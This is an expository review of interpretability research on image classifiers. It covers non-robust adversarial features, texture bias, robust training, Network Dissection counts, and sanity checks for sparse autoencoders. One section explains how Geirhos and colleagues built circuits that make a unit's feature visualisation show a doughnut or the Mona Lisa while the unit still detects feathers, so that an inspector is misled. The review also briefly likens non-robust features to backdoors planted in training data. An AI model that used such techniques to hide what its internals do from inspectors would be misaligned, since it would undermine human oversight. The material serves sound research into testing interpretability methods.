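*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) identified another gap in the definitions used by Ilyas and colleagues. If a useful, robust feature is added to a useless one that is easy to disturb, the sum counts as useful and non-robust, although only the robust part is useful. They accepted that their definitions allow this, but replied that such sums could not have produced the results of their main experiment.

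### Training on labels that look wrong

For that experiment, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs. They then chose a target class t for each training photograph x and changed the photograph slightly until the network assigned it to that class:

x_adv = arg min L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

L is the network's error when t is treated as the correct label, and ε limits the size of the change. They labelled the changed photograph t, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

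In one version, they chose the target at random for each photograph. In the other, the original class determined the target, so every dog, for example, became a "cat". They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet categories into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish.

| Labels in training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
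|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. With random targets, the visible content of a picture is almost unrelated to its label, so the new network must have learned mainly from the small changes. Fixed targets are a harder test, because the visible content consistently predicts the wrong label. A network that relied on it would label ordinary dogs as cats and score close to zero. An accuracy of 43.7% means the small changes contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

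On this view, an adversarial example made for one network often fools others because the networks have learned similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

The experiment is strong evidence that useful patterns exist in changes people cannot see. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on them when visible features are also available. It also doesn't isolate any single pattern, so it cannot rule out that people could learn to recognise some of them with the contrast turned up. High-low frequency detectors were also puzzling at first, but people came to understand them.

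### Bugs, leaks and artefacts

In August 2019 the journal *Distill* published comments on the paper. One of them, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the wrong labels came from a network that had itself learned from correct ones, so the second network might be copying the first. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, which rules out copying weights. Only features could pass from one to the other, as they had claimed. The reply is convincing, because a second network could not learn to classify ordinary photographs from features that were useless on them.

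A small change might also leak information by very slightly strengthening the visible features of the target class. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that this could account for a small amount of accuracy with random targets. This leakage is unlikely to explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible features still point strongly to the wrong class.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature. They do not fool other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, since their argument requires only that useful non-robust features exist. Because such examples are possible, an adversarial example on its own is not evidence of a hidden useful feature.

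Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how general these features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they used the original method to build datasets containing only robust or only non-robust features. They trained networks on each dataset, both with labels and by three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original images.

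On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. In the original study, training with labels alone had given similar ratios of 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the network design was the same, though they transferred well between different designs trained with labels.

Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method, and compared them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in the training images so that a network associates it with a label. The comparison goes too far, because the wrong-label networks classified ordinary photographs well above chance, which they could not have done by relying on a mark absent from those photographs. Also, a pattern too faint to affect the picture is of little use to a network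 that learns to fill in hidden patches. Non-robust features can still be real cues for naming objects, but they seem to be far less general than edges or fur.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has suggested that some of these patterns may be artefacts. An artefact is systematic, unlike noise, but it arises from the interaction between an instrument and the thing it measures, rather than from that thing alone. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn has not changed. The drop can mislead a naive listener, but someone who understands the cause can use it to work out the train's speed.

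The Gibbs phenomenon is a closer parallel to non-robust features. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden step, it overshoots right beside the step. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't remove it. The overshoot reliably shows where the step is but gives the wrong height. A non-robust feature could likewise predict the label while being partly a product of how the network transforms images. In that case, people would need to explain how the feature arises more than they would need to name it.

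Buckner also takes seriously the possibility that networks detect patterns in the world that people cannot perceive, much as animals with four types of colour receptor see differences that are invisible to most people. He doubts that explanations based on such patterns would ever give people a sense of understanding. However, he describes an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which label from a list a network would assign. Their accuracy was well above chance, so at least some of these images contain cues that people can pick up.

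### Texture and small patches

Around the same time, other researchers made the weaker claim that networks rely on cues people can see but would not normally use to recognise an object.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets that ignore how the parts of an image fit together. They took ResNet-50 and replaced many of its filters with filters one position wide, which limited each unit's receptive field to a small patch. The network scores every patch separately for every class, and the score for the whole image is the average:

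score(class) = (1/N) Σ score(class, patch)

The sum runs over the N patches, so rearranging them would not change the result. A picture of five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle.

With patches 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide, the network's top five answers included the right label 87.6% of the time. With patches 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. The highest-scoring patches often showed something other than the object. For the tench, a large fish, they showed fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch a tench tend to hold it up for the camera.

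BagNets show that small patches contain enough information to classify images, but ordinary networks might use it differently. Brendel and Bethge therefore scrambled images to destroy their overall shape, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The test itself accounts for part of this resilience, because the scrambling method preserves statistics of a network's hidden activations. They also masked parts of an image, one at a time and together. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart had largely independent effects on the score, but distant parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

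Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set shape and texture against each other. They used style transfer, a method that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

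| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

InceptionV1, in which the Circuits researchers found curve and boundary detectors, classified images by texture more than twice as often as by shape. Evidently, a network can have shape features that do not determine its answer when another cue contradicts them. But the bias towards texture is not built into the design. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue, it classified images by shape 81% of the time.

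People can understand all of these cues. Once they have looked at the patches, they can see why fingers go with tench, and elephant skin is easy to name. The studies show that people may guess wrongly which cues a network uses, even though they can recognise those cues when shown them.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the widely accepted view that convolutional networks have a texture bias. They point out that the "texture" in the conflict pictures also included colours and pieces of outline. It often filled the background as well as the object, so there was more of it for the network to detect. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

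Their own test removes one cue at a time and measures the remaining accuracy. They took 800 photographs in 16 categories and made four altered versions of each. They cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. A 6×6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of a single part. A smoothing filter that largely preserves edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of written names. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

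| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape reduced performance the most in every row. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance.

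However, the transformations are not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left about 18% of the shape. The gap between 79.5% and 27.6% therefore partly reflects how much of each cue the transformations removed. Shuffling also creates artificial seams, which may themselves confuse a network. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression is incomplete and can introduce artefacts.

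Comparisons within a column are safer because they use the same images for people and networks. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about 20% of its accuracy when the smoothing filter reduced texture, while people lost about 2%. So the network depended on texture more than people did, even if it depended more on local shape than on texture.

Conflict pictures test which cue a network follows when two disagree, while suppression tests how much it needs each cue. A network may label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant and still need local shape to recognise ordinary photographs. Which cues a network relies on also depends on the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical and aerial images, and found that those trained on medical images relied more on colour and those trained on aerial images more on texture.

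Reliance on local shape would fit the layer-by-layer view better than reliance on texture, since curves, corners and boundaries are local shapes. But suppression experiments change the image and measure only the network's final answer, so they cannot show whether people can read the units that respond to local shape.

### Training networks to ignore small changes

If non-robust features are what make networks hard to read, training that discourages them should make networks clearer. Robust training, also called adversarial training, replaces the usual objective with

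min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. For each training image, the procedure searches for the small change δ that increases the error L most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. A feature that a small change can reverse is no longer worth using. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that the gradients of robust networks, which indicate how each pixel affects the result, line up much better with what people see in the image. When a large change fools one of these networks, the altered picture often looks to people like the new class.

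Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at the features themselves. They trained one ResNet-50 normally and another robustly, and compared their last hidden layers. Let R(x) be the list of activations in that layer. Starting from one photograph x₁, they searched for a change that would give it the activations of a different photograph x₂:

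δ* = arg min ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

In the normal network, the result usually still looked like x₁, even though its activations almost matched those of x₂. Pictures of quite different things could therefore have nearly the same features. In the robust network, the result came to resemble x₂. Matching the activations closely required changes much larger than those the network had learned to resist, so the improvement extends well beyond the range covered in training.

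Engstrom and colleagues also ran feature visualisation without regularisation. The normal network produced the familiar meaningless patterns. In the robust network, a given unit produced recognisable patterns from different starting images, and the photographs that activated it most showed similar things. They could also add stripes or red limbs to an unrelated photograph by raising the activation of a single unit.

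These results are evidence against the strongest form of the view, that useful features must be unreadable. Robust networks classify images using features that look far more familiar to people, with only a modest loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues' ratio of 0.791 is further evidence, since robust features supported most of the original accuracy under every training method they tried.

But robust training produces a different network with different features and does not make an existing network readable. The reply concedes this point to Ilyas and colleagues, who had written that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful unless researchers change how they train the network. Engstrom and colleagues describe robust training as a human prior, because people choose changes that they ignore themselves and require the network to ignore them too.

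A clearer picture of a feature can still leave out some of what the feature responds to. Engstrom and colleagues judged the features by eye, and a unit that resists small changes to an image may still be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated patterns. Fel and colleagues add that robust training may push networks towards easy features, so some of the gain in clarity could come from the networks using simpler features.

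## The view that the methods make features look readable

Much of the evidence for readable features, including that from Engstrom and colleagues, comes from people looking at pictures and judging what they show. Sceptics accept that networks contain some readable features, but argue that the usual methods can produce a convincing picture whether or not the reading is right. Researchers choose which units to show, look mainly at a unit's strongest responses, and constrain the optimisation until its images look natural. The psychologist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte warned in 2015 that the hand-picked units might be exceptions.

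Another method, the saliency map, had already failed in this way. It is a heat map that researchers lay over a photograph to show which parts led a network to its answer. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a 2018 test in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Many of the saliency methods they tested produced nearly the same maps as before. The maps often resembled the output of a plain edge detector, which does not use the network at all. They had looked plausible because people notice edges too.

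### Stating a reading so that it can fail

According to Leavitt and Morcos, a picture of what excites a unit encourages three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the picture is typical of what the unit responds to, that the unit has a clearly defined function, and that the network as a whole works the way the unit does.

They illustrate the first with an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, a unit that responds to random noise. Suppose its activation measures how probable an image of 10,000 pixels is, if each pixel varies independently around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 0.1. The most probable single image is uniform grey, so an optimiser would return a grey square. But almost every noise image lies at a distance of about 10 from uniform grey, give or take 0.07, where distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The optimal image looks like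 none of the images the unit detects in practice.

Their remedy is to state each claim so that an experiment could show it to be false. They work through a series of claims about selective units, meaning units that respond to one kind of feature:

| Strength | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective units are the foundation of how networks function | Nothing definite |
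| Weak | If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective units | Finding none |
| Average | If selectivity is needed for the highest accuracy, removing selective units should lower accuracy | No loss of accuracy |
| Strong | Removing curve units should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each unit is | A loss unrelated to selectivity |

The strong version of this view also includes an alternative hypothesis, that the network relies on directions more than on single units. If this is right, setting the activation along a curve direction to zero should do more damage than removing the curve units.

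Most feature visualisations support only the weak claim, since they show just that a unit with a certain preference exists. Researchers studying curve detectors went further by testing their reading with drawn curves and angles that could have contradicted it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that research on causes and mechanisms now meets Leavitt and Morcos's standard better than other interpretability work, but rates that research's hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. It argues that a proper test needs a stable unit that researchers can change, a predicted effect and a clear criterion for failure, which are often hard to supply with current methods.

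### A network altered to mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a unit's feature visualisation can differ greatly from what the unit responds to. Starting from InceptionV1, they built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

The construction uses two existing units, F for feathers and D for doughnuts, and a small added classifier E. The classifier outputs 1 if the network's input is a photograph and 0 if it is an image from the optimiser. Three more units combine these:

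B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a number at least as large as any activation of D or F. Suppose k is 10, D is 2 and F is 5:

| Input | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Image from the optimiser | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A copies the feather unit on photographs but the doughnut unit during feature visualisation, so the search moves towards a doughnut. The classifier can easily tell the search's images from photographs because the search starts from noise and its images never come to resemble photographs. It correctly classified 99.49% of images it had not been trained on.

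Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit for every unit in the last layer and shuffled all the visualisations. They could also make the units display an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa. InceptionV1's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second construction needs no classifier. Optimised images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does, so an extra unit with a large negative bias can respond to optimised images but not to photographs. For example, if the extra unit's filter gives at most 10 on photographs, a bias of −10 keeps its output at zero on all of them. If optimisation can raise the filter's value to 50, the extra unit contributes 40 and steers the search. With such units added to one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units had almost identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

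One reply is that researchers found curve detectors in networks that nobody had tampered with. Nothing in ordinary training would also lead a network to develop a circuit that recognises feature visualisations, because the training data contain no such images. Geirhos and colleagues accept that deliberate deception may rarely be plausible, and present their circuits as a proof of concept. The circuits matter most when a network's builder has a motive to hide something from an inspector.

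Comparing the visualisation with the photographs that produce the strongest activation would expose both constructions, since the photographs would still show feathers. But this check is not guaranteed to work. Geirhos and colleagues cite Nanfack and colleagues (2024), who altered networks so that the top photographs changed while the visualisations stayed the same.

### Unaltered networks

The fooling circuit works by sending photographs and optimised images along different paths, so Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in an ordinary InceptionV1. They used the units of the last layer because each stands for a known class. If the visualisation for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

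For each layer, they measured how similarly two images activate the units, using a rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their exact sizes. They then rescaled the result:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the similarity between a visualisation and photographs of its class, s_same is the similarity between photographs of one class, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For example, if the similarity is 0.5 between two cat photographs, 0.3 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.32 between a cat photograph and a cat visualisation, the rescaled score is 0.1.

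The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for a visualised cat differed from those for a real cat about as much as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would. The score rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their result shows that the network processes a visualisation differently from natural images in reaching a high "cat" score, but it is less clear that the picture misidentifies what the unit detects. A visualisation may repeat ears and fur across the whole frame and leave out the sofa that appears in a photograph of a cat, which would change the activations in every layer even if the unit detects ears and fur. The test also covers only last-layer units, for which processing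 can diverge in many more layers than for a curve detector in the fifth layer.

They recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, always together with other methods, but not to confirm an interpretation of a feature.

### What the best image can prove

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no version of the method can be guaranteed to avoid these problems in general if it shows only the images with the highest and lowest activations.

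The theorem assumes every pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, and the unit's activation also lies between 0 and 1. It also assumes the search works perfectly, so a person receives the exact images that give the highest and lowest activations, together with those two numbers. The person may know what general kind of function the unit computes, but not its weights. They can use any rule to predict the activation for a new image, and the rule's accuracy is measured by its largest error over all possible images.

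Without any picture, someone who knows the two extreme activations can always guess halfway between them, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that nobody can guarantee anything better. For every unit f and every rule, there is another unit f′ of the same kind, with the same best and worst images, for which

largest error ≥ (highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

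This holds for neural networks, including trained ones, and even for functions that only rise or only fall. A second theorem shows that the person cannot reliably tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

An example with a single grey pixel shows why. Suppose one unit's activation rises steadily from 0 for black to 1 for white, while another's rises slowly to 0.02 at a brightness of 0.98, then sharply to 1. Black activates both units least and white activates both most. But at a brightness of 0.98, the first unit's activation is 0.98 and the second's is 0.02, so any single guess based on those two extremes is wrong by at least 0.48 for one of the units.

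With two pixels, even purely linear units can reach their lowest and highest values on the same images but respond differently to others. Suppose one unit computes 0.9 times the first pixel plus 0.1 times the second, and the other swaps the weights. Both are lowest when both pixels are black and highest when both are white, but if only the first pixel is white, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

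The linear case depends on how the method limits the image. With Erhan and colleagues' limit on overall size, each unit's best image would be its own filter, so the two units would look different. But deep units are not linear, and neither limit gives a general guarantee for them. People need strong additional knowledge. For example, if they know that the activation changes only slightly between similar images, they can sometimes tell which extreme a new image is closer to.

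The theorem rules out a guarantee, but visualisations could still be useful. Almost all possible images are noise that no camera would produce, so a rule can have a huge worst-case error and still work well on photographs. Experiments are needed to measure how well people predict activations for photographs. The theorem also assumes that nobody looks at the weights, but the Circuits researchers did.

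Adding the top photographs does not solve the problem, because two functions can share their ten highest points and still differ widely nearby. Top photographs and optimised images both come from the upper end of a unit's range, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Photographs from every band of activation, drawn stimuli and the weights provide different information. The evidence for curve detectors comes largely from these sources, so the theorem does little to weaken it. The theorem casts more doubt on the names of the many units that were labelled after a quick look at a visualisation and a few photographs.

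### Two networks that draw the same skull

A different doubt is about the networks themselves. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull but have very different hidden units.

These networks draw pictures rather than classify them. Each network takes the position of one pixel, given as its horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network for every position draws the whole picture. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at every position also gives an image, which shows everything the unit does without anyone having to pick examples or run an optimiser.

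The first network came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time and made mutated versions of the networks behind the ones they chose. Visitors arrived at the skull without setting out to make one. To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

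In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show an irregular patchwork with fine patterns that look nothing like a skull, and the two sides match only in the final output. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or close one eye, while changing one weight in the trained network usually distorted the skull and broke its symmetry. The same contrast appeared for a butterfly and an apple.

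Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as the shape of an eye socket, separately in several places. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. They suspect that large networks have the same problem, and that studying single units or small groups of units draws attention away from it.

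Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the order is present but spread across units, as supporters of readable directions could argue. They used principal component analysis to look at other directions, and changed many weights at once along random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. This is evidence that a simple rotation of the units would not reveal hidden order in the trained network, though it does not rule out every possible set of directions.

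*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms: two networks can give the same output for every observed input and still respond differently when someone changes their internal parts. The skull example shows that a correct output is not evidence of tidy features inside the network.

For image classifiers, the comparison shows only what is possible. A classifier has to recognise eyes in thousands of photographs, so training favours features it can reuse, whereas a network that draws only one picture gains nothing from a general concept of an eye. A convolutional network also applies the same filter at every position, so it cannot learn one edge detector for the left half of the image and a different one for the right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such designs might reduce the problem or make it worse, and that training on many skulls might produce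 a more unified network, but they had not tested this.

Their evidence about large models comes mostly from inconsistent answers. In one example, an image generator could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. The generator may have separate mechanisms for the two hands, but this is a guess about the inside of a network from its output, and the skulls are a reason to distrust such guesses.

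A fractured feature can also be readable. InceptionV1 has separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which is duplication by Kumar and colleagues' standard, but people can understand both sets. In the skull experiment, people could see the disorder as soon as they looked at the units, because the pictures were complete.

### Random directions that pass the tests

Researchers usually report scores as well as pictures for sparse autoencoders. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found a network's real features.

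They first made artificial activations whose features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 features from a dictionary of 3,200 random directions. They then trained four types of autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real networks, the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variance. However, three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth type, Top-K, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, Top-K recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none.

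Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder was random. In the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can change, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) must stay at 0.8 or above. In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine what activates each direction stay random.

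Most of these tests used language models. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder, with 73,728 directions, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Variance accounted for | Finding a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

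The second column of scores shows how accurately the single best direction identifies a concept, such as positive sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows whether changing the amounts of some directions can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

They also had a language model describe 200 directions from each version, then use each description to predict which new texts would activate that direction. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With so many directions, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a few impressive examples are weak evidence.

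Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the random versions "match" trained ones. They use the best random version for each measure, and no single version does well on all of them. Across their three test layers, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance, 21 of 30 on finding concepts and 20 of 30 on editing. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of directions had descriptions with a prediction accuracy above 70%.

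The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Each direction in this layer has 2,304 numbers, and two random directions of that length typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. But a direction made of 0.8 times its random start and 0.6 times a real feature at right angles to that start stays within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature, so it could pick up much of that feature. The stricter versions, whose directions or encoder weights cannot move at all, are a fairer test of randomness, and they fall further behind on editing. They still score well enough that a good result means little without a random baseline.

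There is less evidence for image networks. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders for CLIP with versions whose weights were all random. For each direction, they looked at photographs that activated it at several different levels. Some trained directions in the third and ninth layers showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in the fifth and seventh were ambiguous. They judged this by eye and gave no scores, so the comparison is open to the same doubts as other visual judgements.

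They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders as such, and recommend that researchers train the random versions alongside any new autoencoder. Drawn stimuli could make the comparison stricter for image networks, because a random direction may respond more to photographs that contain curves, but it is much less likely to respond to a drawn curve at one orientation, with a response that weakens steadily as the curve turns.

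## How many features match a named concept

Counting the features that match a named concept is a simple way to compare the four views. If people can read networks layer by layer, most units should match a named concept, with colours and textures in the early layers and objects in the later ones. If the readable features are directions, many units should match no concept, and well-chosen directions should match more often than units do. If networks rely on patterns people do not recognise, many features should match no concept, however long the list of names. Sceptics of the methods expect the count to depend on how researchers count, and to fall when they look beyond a unit's strongest responses.

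Published counts for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet range from 4% to 76%.

### How Network Dissection scores a unit

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested every unit as a possible detector for each of 1,197 named concepts. They merged several collections of labelled pictures into one, called Broden. In most of these pictures, people had marked which pixels belong to which object, part or material. Textures and scenes have one label for the whole picture, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

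The method then works as follows:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the picture and mark the pixels where the value is at least T. These pixels are the unit's mask, M.
4. Compare the mask with the region L that people labelled with a concept, using

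IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The *intersection over union* is the number of pixels in both the mask and the labelled region, divided by the number in at least one of them. Both counts cover all pictures that have labels of the relevant kind, such as objects or colours. The score is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its highest score exceeded 0.04, and named it after the concept with that score.

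Suppose a unit's mask covers 400 pixels, a concept covers 1,000, and they share 100. The score is 100/(400 + 1,000 − 100) = 100/1,300, or about 0.08, nearly twice the cut-off. Yet the mask covers only a tenth of the concept, and three quarters of the mask lies outside it. The unit would pass with as few as 54 shared pixels.

The cut-off is stricter than this suggests, because a mask that covers only about 0.5% of all positions cannot fill a large region. If 20% of the pixels in the collection were grey, a unit whose mask lay entirely on grey pixels would score at most 0.5/20 = 0.025 and fail. For a colour that covered 5% of the pixels, the best possible score would be 0.1. The same score can therefore indicate a good match for a common concept and a poor one for a rare concept.

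Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The method is therefore better for comparing networks than for measuring what share of a network people can read.

### The units that raters could describe

The best-known counts come from human raters, not the overlap score, and cover an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, three people looked at the image patches that most strongly activated a unit, and each described them in a short phrase. The researchers kept the most common phrase or, if all three disagreed, the one whose writer was most confident. A unit counted as interpretable if other raters judged its phrase valid.

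For these interpretable units, the researchers also compared the human phrases with the names Network Dissection had assigned. Raters saw one of the two descriptions, without knowing its source, alongside 15 images with the most active regions highlighted.

| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Share of the layer | Human phrases accepted | Automatic names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 82% | 37% |
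| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 91% | 71% |

Raters could describe 882 of 1,376 units, or 64%. The kinds of description changed with depth, as the layer-by-layer view predicts. Of the first-layer units they could describe, 36 had colour descriptions, 19 had texture and only 2 had object descriptions. In the fifth layer, 114 had object descriptions.

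The automatic names give a lower count. If raters accepted 71% of the names for the 194 interpretable units in the fifth layer, about 138 of the layer's 256 units (54%) had a good automatic name. The same calculation for the first layer gives about 21 of 96 units (22%).

In both counts, the raters saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly, so the sceptics' objection to relying on such images applies. Agreeing with a suggested phrase is also easier than thinking of one, so some accepted phrases may describe their units only loosely.

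### Mixing the units

Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random directions looked as meaningful as single units. If so, the matches would say nothing special about units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the fifth layer of AlexNet, which replaces its 256 activations h with 256 mixtures of them:

r = Qh

Q is a random rotation matrix. Each mixture may respond to several concepts, like the two units in the earlier fur and wheel example. Together, the mixtures still contain all the information, so a network that reverses the rotation before the next layer gives the same outputs as the original.

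The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original. Partial rotations also lowered the number, and larger ones lowered it more. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports a similar drop for two other AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on a different set of scenes, each tested with ten complete rotations. When the researchers retrained the later layers of a scene network from scratch, accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones, so the later layers could use the mixtures almost as well.

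Ordinary training aligned AlexNet's units with named concepts far better than chance would, which is strong evidence that some directions are easier to read than others. The result is weaker evidence against the view that readable features are directions, because supporters of that view do not expect random directions to be readable.

Another of the researchers' results favours directions over single units. An AlexNet trained with batch normalisation had far fewer matching units than one trained without it, but its accuracy was slightly higher, at 50.5% instead of 50.0%. The researchers suspected that rescaling the activations makes it easy for training to rotate features away from single units. The concepts would then still be in the layer, but spread across units.

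The rotation test also shows that top images can be misleading. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction overlapped less with the labels across the whole collection than the original unit did. Szegedy and colleagues had compared only top images, which may be why they saw no difference.

### Why edge detectors score badly

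Broden's list includes 584 objects and 468 scenes but only 47 textures and 11 colours, and it has no category for edges, curves or boundaries. Its labels cover filled regions, while an edge detector's mask follows the outlines of many different things. People can therefore find an edge detector easy to recognise even though it matches no concept on the list.

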